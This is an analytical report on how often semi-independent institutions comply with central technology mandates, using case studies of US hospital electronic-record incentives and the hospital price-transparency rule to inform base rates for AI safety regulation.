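# How often autonomous institutions comply with central technology rules, and what this implies for AI safety standards

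## What counts as a mandate, an autonomous institution and compliance

Governments and other central bodies often order institutions they do not fully control to adopt a technology or technical procedure. A health agency orders hospitals to keep electronic records, a supreme court orders lower courts to post their judgments on one website, and the European Union orders its member states to write cybersecurity rules into national law. The subject now bears on artificial intelligence because governments have begun to set safety rules for the companies that build AI models and the public bodies that use them, and there is not yet a long record of compliance with such rules.

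When a central body orders many semi-independent institutions to follow a technical rule, a forecaster would ask how many will have complied at the deadline, two years later and ten years later. Past orders provide evidence, but less than one might expect. The OECD (2000), an organisation of mostly rich countries, found little hard evidence on compliance but suspected that poor compliance was behind many of its members' regulatory failures.

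### The centre and the institutions

A mandate is a binding requirement that a central body sets. Advice and voluntary promises are not mandates, but a request can become one. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, at first invited researchers to put their papers in a free public archive. Then Congress passed a law, and NIH (2008) announced that the policy would be mandatory from 7 April 2008. As a condition of their grants, researchers now had to submit each accepted manuscript for release within twelve months of publication.

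A rule enforced through payments is slightly harder to classify as a mandate. On 1 October 2014, Medicare, the US federal insurance scheme for older people, began to pay less to hospitals that could not show "meaningful use" of certified electronic records, according to the *2018 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2017) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A hospital could keep its paper files and accept the lower payments. It still makes sense to treat this as a mandate, because the central government set the rule and financially penalised hospitals that did not meet it.

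An autonomous institution is a body that must answer to the centre on some matters but controls its own budget, staff or decisions. *University Autonomy in Europe IV*, the European University Association's comparison of 35 higher education systems, treats organisational, financial, staffing and academic autonomy separately. A university may have one kind without another, for example by choosing its own research but needing a federal agency to pay for it. Formal autonomy is also a weak guide to autonomy in practice. In *Political influence and bureaucratic autonomy* (2008), which draws on data from more than 200 Dutch public organisations, formal autonomy did not reinforce actual autonomy.

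A ministry can instruct its own civil servants and discipline them if they refuse, but it cannot do this to the staff of a hospital with its own board. Sometimes the reason is legal, as when US constitutional law stops Congress from giving orders to the states. More often, the centre does not employ the people who would do the work, and it learns what they did mainly from their own reports.

Scholars of international agreements disagree about why institutions in this position fail to comply. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) describes two schools. Enforcement theorists think states choose to break rules when they benefit from doing so, and recommend monitoring and punishment. Management theorists think states mostly intend to comply but fall short because they lack money or staff, or because the rule is unclear. They consider punishment a waste and recommend help and clearer rules instead.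 Tallberg found both causes in the EU and concluded that the two remedies work best together.

On the enforcement side, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whom Tallberg discusses, argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require only modest changes in what states already do. If they are right, we can't infer how often states will comply with a hard rule from 95% compliance with an easy one.

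### The centre's tools

The centre's main tools are conditional funding (money it pays or withholds depending on compliance), fines, audits, public naming and court action. Medicare began by paying hospitals incentives for electronic records, and later also withheld money from hospitals that did not comply. According to the government page *Eligible Hospital Information*, a hospital could start collecting the incentive payments in any fiscal year from 2011 to 2015, but those that started in 2014 or later received less.

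An enforcement tool can also arrive years after the rule. NIH's public access duty dated from 2008. *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012) notified grantees that, from spring 2013 at the earliest, NIH would delay the next instalment of a grant until the researchers showed that their papers complied. A forecaster who records only the date of the rule will misread any jump in compliance that follows the new tool.

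For late clinical trial results, COGR, an association of American research universities, lists fines of up to $10,000 a day and the possible loss of federal health funding for the whole institution. But penalties that exist are not always used. Tallberg quotes the management theorists Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who thought that treaties rarely grant the power to impose sanctions and that governments rarely use it when they have it. A record of past cases therefore needs to show both whether each penalty existed and whether anyone imposed it.

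Regulators often use several enforcement tools in sequence. CMS began monitoring and enforcing the American rule on hospital prices on 1 January 2021. For a hospital that does not comply, CMS's *Hospital Price Transparency* lists a warning notice, a request for a corrective plan, a fine and publication of the penalty on a CMS website. In the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a member state a letter of formal notice and can later refer the case to the Court of Justice, which alone can rule definitively that the state has broken EU law. In December 2025 the Commission's cases over states' failure to report national laws had lasted 15.2 months on average, longer than the 12-month target.

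Centres also help institutions that struggle to comply. The EU helps fund adjustment, issues guidance on unclear rules and gives new members extra time. CMS grants hardship exceptions to hospitals that lack adequate internet access or whose software supplier failed to get its product certified.

Policy scholars classify policy tools in several ways, and their terms can confuse. Schneider and Ingram, in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*, have five categories: authority, incentives, capacity-building, symbolic and hortatory tools, and learning. McDonnell and Elmore, whose scheme appears in Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!*, count a mandate as one tool alongside inducements, capacity building and changes to the system. Cases are easier to compare if "mandate" means the requirement and "tool" means whatever the centre uses to back it.

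### Three ways to count

Formal compliance means that the required law, document, office or file exists. Full compliance means that an outside check finds every required element present. The on-time rate is the share of institutions that comply by the original deadline.

Suppose a health ministry orders 100 hospitals to file a plan for restoring patient records after a cyberattack. Each plan must name a responsible officer, list the backup copies and report the result of a trial restoration. By the deadline, 20 hospitals have filed, and two years later 90 have. Inspectors read all 90 plans and find that 50 contain every required element. Most of the others skipped the trial restoration. Formal compliance is 90%, full compliance is 50% and the on-time filing rate is 20%. The ministry could truthfully publish any of these as "the compliance rate". If some of the first 20 plans were incomplete,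 the on-time rate for full compliance was below 20%.

Official statistics on compliance seldom cover how a law is applied in practice. An EU directive, for example, is a law that each member state must carry out by passing a national law of its own, a step called transposition. The European Commission wants member states to adopt EU law "on time, completely and correctly", and it keeps separate counts of directives that a state has not transposed and directives that it has transposed wrongly. Neither count covers what employers, inspectors and courts do once the national law is in force.

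That omission matters when reading Tallberg, who concluded that the EU system deals with detected violations so effectively that non-compliance is only temporary. Gerda Falkner's research teams examined enforcement and application as well as legislation in 102 case studies of EU rules on working time, equal treatment and other social policy. *Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States* (Falkner 2010) reports serious problems almost everywhere once enforcement and application are counted. In one group of countries, which Falkner calls a "world of dead letters", parliaments pass the law but courts, labour inspectorates and civil society are too weak to make it effective. Falkner also notes that much of the research relies on EU data about notification and infringement cases, and that the Commission hardly ever opens a case over non-application. Tallberg's conclusion may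 well be right about formal compliance but wrong about full compliance.

Who checks compliance also matters. Hospitals show meaningful use of electronic records by attesting to it on an official website. This is stronger evidence of compliance than simply having a system, but weaker than an inspection.

Deadlines can be just as hard to define. The American law that requires sponsors to post clinical trial results took effect on 27 September 2007, but the detailed regulation took effect on 18 January 2017, with compliance due from 18 April 2017, according to the official summary *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*. The on-time rate can change a great deal depending on which date is used. Other rules set a separate deadline for each document. China's Supreme People's Court requires courts to submit each judgment for online publication within seven days of its taking effect, according to *China to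 Publish All Court Judgments with Some Privacy Protections*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The court revised its rules from 1 October 2016, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2017), so figures from before and after that date measure compliance with different texts.

### Base rates, reference classes and denominators

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to supply that rate. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team on a new school curriculum in Israel. The team's members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and none of the rest had finished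 in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum. In Kahneman's own account, in McKinsey Quarterly, the other teams are the reference class, and their record of failure and delay is the base rate.

Flyvbjerg advises choosing a reference class broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable. All government orders of the past thirty years would make a large class, but most of them are irrelevant to AI safety, and there are almost no past orders on AI safety itself. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies. It also depends on a prior idea of similarity, which is the main difficulty discussed in the forum post *Multitudinous outside views*. In an interview that appears in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman suggested picking more than one class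 and comparing the statistics. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they don't, the forecaster needs to think further.

Another problem is that a forecaster can only use mandates whose uptake somebody measured, and those are probably the ones somebody cared about. Uptake of neglected mandates may well have been lower, and adding more classes will not correct for this.

A compliance rate also depends on its denominator, the total number of cases counted. The European Commission's records for December 2025 can be used to calculate three different rates of non-compliance. On average, a member state had not fully reported national laws for 1.1% of the 1,022 single-market directives then due. Counting every directive that at least one state had still to transpose into national law gives 51 of 1,022, or 5%. For the seven directives whose deadlines had fallen in the previous three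 months, the average shortfall was 61.9%.

Seven directives are a small sample, but the contrast partly answers the forecaster's question. EU states miss most deadlines by at least a few weeks, then pass nearly all the required laws. Overdue directives were 9.7 months late on average, and only 12 were still incomplete in at least one state two years or more after the deadline. The 1.1% figure is a poor guide to the first months of a new rule because it combines that rule with hundreds of older ones. A forecaster needs a hazard rate for those months, which is the chance per month that an institution that has not yet complied will do so.

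Whether we count institutions, documents or people served can matter even more. If ten universities must each post the results of 100 trials and each posts 90, compliance is 90% by document but zero by institution, since no university has fully met the rule. If three large AI developers follow a rule and thirty small ones ignore it, the rule covers 9% of companies in practice but perhaps nearly all users. Counting users may be better for judging safety, unless the danger lies with the small developers.

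Exemptions also affect the compliance rate. Hospitals that bill Medicaid, the insurance scheme for people on low incomes, but not Medicare are exempt from the payment cuts for failing to meet the electronic records requirements. Under the price rule, CMS deems federally owned or operated hospitals already compliant. Counting those hospitals as successes raises the rate without any check of their websites.

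The table lists the eight cases and gives the original deadline where a central authority later moved it. Chinese courts have to use the national site that the Supreme People's Court launched on 1 July 2013, according to the court's own account in China Daily's *Judicial Transparency of Chinese Courts* (2015).

| Centre | Institutions | Rule | Deadline | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | Over 4,800 US hospitals | Make meaningful use of certified electronic records | 1 October 2014 (first cuts) | Payment, then withheld money |
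| CMS | US hospitals | Post prices online | 1 January 2021 | Warnings and fines |
| NIH; US Congress | Universities and other research bodies | Deposit research papers; post trial results | Papers: within 12 months of publication, from 7 April 2008. Trials: within a year of primary completion (final data collection for the main outcome), regulation binding from 18 April 2017 | Withheld grants; fines |
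| Supreme People's Court | More than 3,000 Chinese courts | Submit judgments for a national website | Seven days after each takes effect, from 1 January 2014 | Order from the top court |
| US Congress | American states | Issue secure driving licences; keep sex-offender registers to a federal standard | 11 May 2008; 27 July 2009 | Refusal of licences for federal purposes; withheld police grants |
| European Union | 27 member states | Transpose a cybersecurity directive; name AI regulators | 17 October 2024; 2 August 2025 | Court action |
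| White House budget office | US federal agencies | Apply safeguards to their own high-risk uses of AI | 1 December 2024; 3 April 2026 under a replacement order | Public inventories of AI uses |
| State governments, chiefly California | Developers of the most capable AI models | Publish a safety framework | 1 January 2026 | Fines |

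## American hospitals and electronic health records

The economic stimulus package that the US Congress passed in February 2009 included a law known as HITECH, short for Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health. The law offered hospitals and doctors money for using electronic health records and scheduled cuts in Medicare payments for those that still weren't using them a few years later. Hospitals had lacked a strong reason to buy such systems on their own. A system with advanced features usually cost more than $10 million, according to *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014), and insurers kept much of the saving from better care.

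### Payments, then penalties

To collect Medicare incentive payments, a hospital needed certified software and had to show that its staff made "meaningful use" of it. For example, staff had to record diagnoses, allergies and smoking status electronically, and order medication by computer for more than 30% of patients taking any. The requirements had three stages, each stricter than the last. Stage 1 covered the recording and reporting of clinical information, and Stage 2 added functions and encouraged clinicians to use the information to improve care, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*.

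Almost no hospital could have met Stage 1 when HITECH passed. Wolf, Harvell and Jha (2012), in *Hospitals Ineligible For Federal Meaningful-Use Incentives Have Dismally Low Rates Of Adoption*, matched twelve of its objectives to questions in a 2009 survey. Only 2.1% of short-term acute care hospitals, the general hospitals that the law covered, met all twelve.

Dranove and colleagues describe how Medicare calculated the payments. Each hospital's base amount was $2 million, plus about $200 for each discharge in a year from the 1,150th to the 23,000th. Medicare multiplied the base by its own share of the hospital's inpatient days. It paid the full result in the first year, then 75%, 50% and 25% of it in the next three. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and half its inpatient days from Medicare patients would have received about $1.9 million in the first year and $4.7 million in all. Hospitals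 that already had electronic records were also eligible.

Medicaid ran a similar scheme for hospitals where at least 10% of patients were on Medicaid, and it was more lenient at the start. CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Medicaid Incentive Payments* (2018) shows that the scheme paid hospitals $6.6 billion, about $3.0 billion of which went to those that had only adopted, installed or upgraded a system.

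The penalties began on 1 October 2014. Medicare raises its standard hospital payment rate each year, and a hospital that could not show meaningful use of electronic health records lost a quarter of that increase. Under the law, the loss would later rise to three quarters.

Published totals for the programme differ because they count different things. HITECH authorised at most $27 billion for hospitals and clinicians together, a figure the American Hospital Association (2017) was still using eight years after the law passed. The $21 billion reported in Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* covers acute care hospitals alone and is consistent with government payment records. Through 2016, hospitals had received $14.6 billion from Medicare, according to CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Medicare Incentive Payments* (2018), and $6.3 billion from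 Medicaid, for a total of $20.9 billion. By autumn 2018 the hospital total was $21.8 billion. Clinicians had received another $16.2 billion, bringing the programme's cost to about $38 billion, well above the original ceiling.

### How many hospitals adopted

The latest official rate is 99.4%, for American acute care hospitals in 2024, excluding those the federal government runs. The federal health technology office, ONC, published it in June 2026 and said it would not formally report the statistic again.

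The 99.4% figure comes from a survey that the American Hospital Association sends to every hospital's chief executive. In 2024, 2,253 hospitals (51%) replied, and ONC weighted their answers to represent the rest. ONC determined whether a hospital had a certified system mainly by asking who supplied its software and looking the supplier up on a list of certified products. ONC defines "possessing" a certified system as having a legal agreement with its developer, which is not the same as adopting the system, so the figure measures formal compliance.

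ONC also used a harder test, the "basic" electronic record, which requires a hospital to have ten specific functions in at least one unit, such as medication lists, clinical notes and laboratory results. ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) reports both series, which differ widely in the early years.

| Year | Certified system | Basic record |
|---|---|---|
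| 2008 | not measured | 9% |
| 2010 | not measured | 16% |
| 2012 | 91% | 44% |
| 2014 | 99% | 76% |
| 2016 | 99% | 88% |
| 2018 | 99% | 98% |
| 2024 | 99% | not measured |

In 2012 more than half of the hospitals with a certified system lacked the basic functions. Medicare's payment records for that year match the share of hospitals with the basic functions much more closely than the share with a certified system. Medicare made 579 payments to hospitals in 2011 and 1,991 in 2012. If each went to a different hospital, they reached about one in eight of the country's 4,629 short-term acute care hospitals in the first year and 43% in the second.

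The starting point depends just as much on the definition. In 2008, only 9% of hospitals had a basic electronic record, but 76% already kept patient records at least partly on computer. Saying that HITECH took hospitals from 9% to 99% combines the low start of one series with the high end of another, which makes the change look faster than it was.

### The comparison with hospitals that could not be paid

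A rise after a law is weak evidence that the law caused it, so Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) used a comparison group. HITECH paid only short-term acute care hospitals, which allowed them to compare 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015. They treated 2008 to 2010 as the period before the programme began and 2011 to 2015 as the period after.

The study uses difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group changed and subtracts one change from the other. The outcome is the yearly rise in the adoption rate in percentage points, so a group that goes from 30% to 44% in a year has gained 14 points.

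| | Yearly gain, 2008–10 | Yearly gain, 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |
| Difference | | | 7.8 |

The study reports 7.9 points a year, and rounding probably explains the gap. Over the five years from 2011, that comes to about 40 points. Eligible hospitals gained about 71 points in those years, so on this estimate the programme accounts for a little over half of the rise.

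The subtraction is valid only if the yearly gain of the eligible hospitals would also have grown by 3.2 points without HITECH. Nobody can observe that, so the case for assuming it depends on how similar the two groups were.

The ineligible hospitals, which were long-term care, rehabilitation and psychiatric hospitals, were not very similar to the eligible ones. According to Wolf and colleagues, 75% of the long-term hospitals and 67% of the rehabilitation hospitals were for-profit, against 16% of ordinary hospitals, and more than 80% of each type had fewer than 100 beds. The law left these hospitals out mainly because money was short and because lawmakers doubted they were ready for electronic records. If those doubts were right, adoption would have sped up more at eligible hospitals even without payments, and the estimate of 7.9 is too high.

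Two other facts support the same conclusion. New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and the eligible hospitals were further along in this process. In 2009, 12% of them had at least a basic electronic record, compared with 2% to 6% of the ineligible types. The definition of a basic record was also designed for acute care. It includes viewing radiology results, which many psychiatric hospitals rarely need, so a psychiatric hospital could have much of an electronic record system without counting as an adopter.

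Two other biases could make the estimate of 7.9 too low. Hospitals knew from February 2009 that money was coming, so HITECH may have caused some of the gains in the "before" period. The programme could also have helped the ineligible hospitals, since many of them belonged to chains, and a chain that bought a system for its general hospitals might have extended it to its rehabilitation hospitals. On balance the estimate is probably somewhat high, but these problems seem unlikely to explain all of it.

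### Would hospitals have adopted anyway?

Some critics of the programme think hospitals would have adopted electronic records without it. Adler-Milstein told Health Data Management that the results by type of hospital suggest otherwise, because HITECH had a large effect on for-profit hospitals, which had not been investing before. This is only modest evidence against the critics, because for-profit hospitals started behind and so had more room to catch up, whatever the cause. In 2010, 20% of them had fully electronic records, compared with 39% of non-profit hospitals.

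Dranove and colleagues provide a better test because they compared eligible hospitals with one another, so they did not need the ineligible ones. Under the payment formula, some eligible hospitals could expect much more money than others relative to their costs. Adoption sped up more after 2008 at the hospitals with more at stake, as we would expect if the money mattered. The sample was 854 independent hospitals, and a hospital counted as an adopter once it had signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, computerised ordering or electronic notes by physicians.

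Before HITECH, 9.6% of the hospitals without either function adopted one each year. The incentives raised that rate by about 70%, to roughly 16% a year. The equivalent monthly hazard rates are about 0.8% and 1.4%. The 70% estimate is imprecise, but the data rule out an increase of less than 22%.

By 2011, 77% of the independent hospitals had adopted electronic health records. Dranove and colleagues estimate that without HITECH the figure would have been 67%, and would have reached 77% by 2013. On this evidence, HITECH brought adoption forward by about two years, and the critics are partly right, since most of the hospitals that had adopted by 2011 would have done so without it.

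The average adopter received $6.2 million, and 77 hospitals collected money for every 10 that adopted because of the programme, so each extra adopter cost about $48 million. This somewhat overstates the cost of adoption, because the programme was also paying hospitals to use their systems well. Dranove and colleagues still suspected that the government could have achieved meaningful use for much less, and pointed out that the law already contained penalties.

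The two-year estimate is limited by its data, which stop in 2011, the year payments began and three years before the penalties. The 2013 date comes from extending a curve. The sample excludes hospitals in chains, as well as critical-access hospitals, which are very small, remote and the most likely to need help. The standard was also low, since 48% of the independent hospitals had already met it in 2008, so the programme had less to add.

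The ineligible hospitals, which got no direct payments, adopted electronic records slowly. At 3.3 percentage points a year, they would have reached only about 20% by 2015, when 84% of acute care hospitals had a basic record, according to Healthcare Dive. Their adoption rate gives a rough idea of how much cheaper software and changing professional habits could do alone. But it can't show what a general hospital would have done without the law, or whether the payments mattered more than the threat of penalties, because eligible hospitals faced both. The same hospitals were later ordered to post their prices, with fines and no payments, and their response to that order is more informative about penalties.

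The study also does not show whether the unpaid group would have caught up eventually, though later figures suggest that many would have. TechTarget reports that in 2024 more than two thirds of American mental health and substance use treatment facilities kept only electronic records, though just 38% of those run by state governments did. These facilities are a broader group than the psychiatric hospitals of 2009, so the comparison is loose.

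### Which hospitals lagged

In 2010, small, rural and critical-access hospitals were less likely than others to have fully electronic records. The share was 26% for hospitals with fewer than 100 beds and 43% for the largest, 27% for rural hospitals and 38% for urban and suburban ones, and 24% for critical-access hospitals and 37% for others. By 2024, ONC counted more than 99% of hospitals in each group as having certified systems.

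Under stricter definitions, the gaps between hospitals grew before they shrank. Anzalone, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, analysed the same survey from 2008 to 2023. The share of hospitals with "comprehensive" records, which require 24 functions across all of a hospital's clinical units, rose from 2% in 2008 to 75% in 2020. The gap between rural and urban hospitals was widest in 2016, at 25 percentage points, because urban hospitals had moved first. That year, the two groups were almost equally likely to have certified software. Anzalone and colleagues attribute the rural lag to thin margins, small technical teams and the cost of optional software modules.

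### Records that do not travel

One purpose of HITECH was to let records follow patients between hospitals and doctors, but adopting electronic records did not achieve this by itself. ONC counts a hospital as exchanging records fully if it at least sometimes sends them, receives them, looks them up elsewhere and adds outside data to its own system. Only 23% of hospitals did all four in 2014, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital interoperability push moving from adoption to 'routine' use, ONC says*, although 99% had certified software. The share rose to 46% in 2018 and 70% in 2023, when, Becker's Hospital Review notes, only 43% did all four routinely.

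In ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals 2023* (2024), 71% of hospitals said they routinely had access to the outside information they needed, but only 42% said their clinicians routinely used it when treating patients.

One explanation is that hospitals did what the programme paid for. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that 98% of hospitals took part and some critics saw meaningful use as a box-ticking exercise that rewarded required processes but set no targets for results. Research has found no effect of meaningful use on spending per patient or hospitals' operating margins, according to *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*, although the evidence that electronic records improve safety is stronger. In 2016 Congress passed a separate law requiring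 health data to be shared, but ten years later ONC still described information blocking as widespread.

The decision about whom to pay probably contributed too. Nearly a third of Medicare patients who leave an ordinary hospital go on to rehabilitation or similar care. Wolf and colleagues warned in 2012 that paper records at those providers would make electronic records less valuable at the hospitals that had been paid. In 2023, only 16% of hospitals sent care summaries to most or all of the long-term and post-acute care providers they dealt with.

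## American hospitals and the order to post prices

Since 1 January 2021 American hospitals have had to publish their prices online. CMS, the agency that issued the order, had paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, but this time it offered no money and relied on the threat of fines. Estimates of the share of hospitals that complied in the winter of 2022–23 range from 24.5% to 70%, mostly because each checker defined compliance differently.

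### What hospitals must post

Hospitals had a duty to publish prices before the 2021 rule. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act told them to make public a list of their standard charges. At first CMS accepted a policy explaining how people could ask to see the list, according to the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, 2024). From 2019 the list had to be online. But few patients or insurers pay the list price. Their payments depend mostly on rates that each hospital negotiates with each insurer, and hospitals had treated those rates as confidential, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, *Health Care Transparency*, 2024). Hospital groups challenged the 2021 rule in court and lost, according to Healthcare Dive.

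The rule requires each hospital to post a machine-readable file, meaning one that software can process, covering everything it charges for. For each item, the file gives the list price, the cash price, the price negotiated with each insurance plan, and the lowest and highest negotiated prices. The hospital must also post a consumer-friendly list of at least 300 "shoppable" services, which patients can schedule in advance, such as a colonoscopy. Instead of the list, it can offer an online tool that estimates a patient's bill.

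At first the maximum fine was just over $100,000 a year. CMS (2021) announced that from January 2022 a noncompliant hospital with more than 30 beds would owe $10 per bed per day, up to $5,500 a day or $2,007,500 a year. A 200-bed hospital that ignored the rule for a full year would owe $730,000. The fine for hospitals with 30 beds or fewer is $300 a day.

### Four estimates from one winter

CMS checked a random sample of 235 hospital websites in January and February 2021, just after the rule took effect, and found that 27% met its criteria for both parts of the rule. It repeated the check on 600 hospitals between September and November 2022, and 421 (70%) passed.

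HHS OIG downloaded price files from 100 hospitals between January and March 2023. It drew 30 at random from the 375 in the three largest hospital chains and 70 from the other 5,504. Three of the 30 and 34 of the 70 broke at least one requirement. Scaling each group up to its full size gives an estimated 2,711 non-compliant hospitals out of 5,879 (46%), so about 54% complied. Because the sample was small, the 90% confidence interval for compliance runs from about 45% to 63%.

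PatientRightsAdvocate, a non-profit that campaigns for public prices, reviewed 2,000 hospitals and judged 24.5% fully compliant. Axios' *A quarter of hospitals in full compliance with transparency rule* reported that result in February 2023 alongside a figure of 65% from Turquoise Health, a company that collects price data.

| Checker | When | Hospitals | Test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | Sept–Nov 2022 | 600 with more than 30 beds | Requirements that any visitor to the website can check | 70% |
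| Turquoise Health | Reported Feb 2023 | Not stated | "Robust" negotiated prices posted | 65% |
| HHS OIG | Jan–March 2023 | 100, representing 5,879 of all sizes | Every requirement on its checklist | 54% |
| PRA | Reported Feb 2023 | 2,000 | Full compliance, with no large gaps in the prices | 24.5% |

The highest and lowest compliance figures are 45 percentage points apart. CMS's own figure rose by 43 points in the 20 months between its two checks, during which CMS sent hundreds of warnings and raised the maximum fine eighteenfold. The choice of checker therefore changed the measured compliance rate slightly more than time and enforcement together did.

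CMS, HHS OIG and PRA nearly agree on how many hospitals had posted anything. CMS found a machine-readable file at 93% of the hospitals it sampled in 2022, up from 51% in early 2021. HHS OIG found a file at all 30 chain hospitals and at 65 of the other 70, which is also 93% after weighting. PRA classed only 5.8% of hospitals as totally non-compliant. Formal compliance was thus above 90%, but they disagree about full compliance, which depends on what the files contain.

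Full compliance is so much lower partly because a hospital must pass every test. If a rule has 20 requirements and a hospital has a 98% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 20 is only 67%. In practice failures cluster, since a hospital with no file fails everything at once, but minor faults still matter because any one of them is enough to fail. Of the 70 hospitals outside the big chains that HHS OIG reviewed, 19 had not given negotiated prices for each insurer and plan, 21 had not updated their file within a year and 17 had named it incorrectly.

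Checkers also disagree about how to treat blank cells. A blank may mean that the hospital is hiding a price or that it doesn't offer the service. CMS left such cases out of its 2022 assessment because only the hospital could settle them. PRA failed hospitals when most of the price data was missing or incomplete. The American Hospital Association argues that outside groups ignore CMS's guidance on what to enter when an insurer pays one price for a bundle of services, so that no individual price exists.

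Compliance estimates differ most for the big chains. PRA found no compliant hospitals at nine chains, including HCA and Tenet, though HCA disputed its analysis. HHS OIG examined the three largest chains separately because PRA had reported low compliance there, and found that 27 of the 30 hospitals it checked complied.

CMS told HHS OIG that its own 2021 sample covered only medium and large hospitals, and that its 2022 sample left out those with 30 beds or fewer. Small hospitals say they find the rule harder to follow, so a compliance rate of 70% is probably too high for hospitals as a whole. CMS also complained that HHS OIG had given the chains 30% of the weight, when about 70% of hospitals belong to a chain. CMS seems to have misread the weighting. The three chains made up 30% of HHS OIG's sample but had only 6% of the weight in its estimate, which is their share of hospitals.

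### Why the rate can fall

PRA went on reviewing 2,000 hospitals, and its results did not rise steadily.

| PRA report | Fully compliant | Federal rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 24.5% | 2022 version |
| July 2023 | 36% | 2022 version |
| February 2024 | 34.5% | 2022 version, plus a duty to try to post accurate prices |
| November 2024 | 21.1% | Standard template added in July 2024 |
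| September 2026 | 49.4% | More price data and a named official added in 2026 |

The fall in 2024 came after CMS tightened the rule. Hospitals could design their own files until 1 July 2024, when CMS began requiring a template with additional fields, so an unchanged file could pass in June and fail in July. Colorado's health policy department, HCPF, also found a decline in its own scores for hospitals, which it attributed to incomplete compliance with the revised federal standards. It thought the scores might recover by spring 2026.

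Hospitals can also fall out of compliance while the rule stays almost the same. Becker's Hospital Review's *34.5% of hospitals complying with price transparency rule, report says* reports that 135 hospitals that had previously complied no longer did in early 2024. The total number of compliant hospitals fell by only about 30 from the previous report, so if PRA checked the same hospitals both times, roughly 100 others came into compliance. Price files need updating every year, whereas adopting electronic records is close to a one-off decision.

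A stricter scorer can also lower the reported rate. Many contracts between hospitals and insurers set prices as a percentage or formula rather than a dollar amount. The 2024 template let hospitals describe the formula, and from January 2025 they also had to estimate the payment in dollars. PRA objects that patients can't calculate a price from these entries. *Setting the Record Straight*, by Cleverley + Associates, a consultancy that works with hospitals, replies that the rule expressly allowed them. The consultancy seems to be right about the rule's wording at the time, though PRA has a fair point about what patients can use. A checker who requires dollar prices will report a lower rate than one who applies the federal text, and the gap will widen as more hospitals switch to formulas.

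### Warnings, fines and the rise of 2026

A warning notice generally gives a hospital 90 days to fix its files before CMS requests a corrective plan. From 2021 to 2023 CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals, mostly after complaints from the public, and took action against 1,287 of them. Two thirds of those actions came in 2023, after CMS had hired a contractor and automated some of the work. CMS (2023) reported that it had increased its full reviews from between 30 and 40 a month to more than 200.

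Fines have been rare. CMS's *Enforcement Actions* lists 27 hospitals notified of fines between June 2022 and May 2025, and a 28th in February 2026. The first 27 equal about 1% of the 2,711 hospitals that HHS OIG estimated were non-compliant in early 2023.

Warnings seem to bring the hospitals that receive them into compliance, at least by CMS's own test. CMS said in 2024 that it had closed more than half of its cases after a warning alone, and that over 99% of hospitals complied after completing a corrective plan. GAO found that CMS checked whether the required fields were present but did not routinely check whether the prices were complete or correct. GAO reports that by June 2026 CMS was piloting automated checks for incomplete and inaccurate files.

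The early rise in compliance came mostly before the fines. In *US Hospital Characteristics Associated With Price Transparency Regulation Compliance*, a study covering 4,484 hospitals, Ji and Kong (2022) found that by December 2021, 68% had posted at least one price negotiated with a private insurer, which is a lenient test. CMS had announced larger fines a month earlier, but they had not taken effect, and it issued no fines until June 2022. Ji and Kong suggest that technical delays, or pressure from CMS and the press, may explain the rise. CMS mainly credits its enforcement and the higher fines. In CMS's figures, compliance rose from 27% to 70%, which implies that about 4% of non-compliant hospitals came into compliance each month, net of any that lapsed. The equivalent rate for electronic records under the incentive payments was about 1.4%, but those systems cost millions of dollars and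 a price file costs far less.

In 2026 CMS tightened the rule again. Where a price depends on a formula, the hospital must now report the median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile of the payments it received, along with the number of payments. Each file must also include an attestation that the data are true and complete, with the name of the chief executive or another senior official. CMS began enforcing these requirements on 1 April, and by June it had sent warnings or requests for corrective plans to more than 500 hospitals (Boak, 2026, *Trump administration warns more than 500 hospitals to provide more price information*). In September, PRA's *Eighth Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Report* (2026) gave a compliance rate of 49.4%, the highest PRA had recorded.

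The warnings probably explain only part of the rise, although its timing fits the idea that enforcement caused it. The rate had risen by 28 points since November 2024, which would be about 1,660 hospitals nationally. Even if all 500 or so warned hospitals had fixed their files by September, they would account for less than a third of the increase. The November 2024 figure was also unusually low because hospitals had only had the new template for a few months, so some recovery was likely anyway. In *Majority of Hospitals Still Noncompliant with Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, PRA attributes the improvement largely to clearer technical specifications and guidance from CMS, even though it wants tougher enforcement. CMS also fined only one hospital in the first half of 2026.

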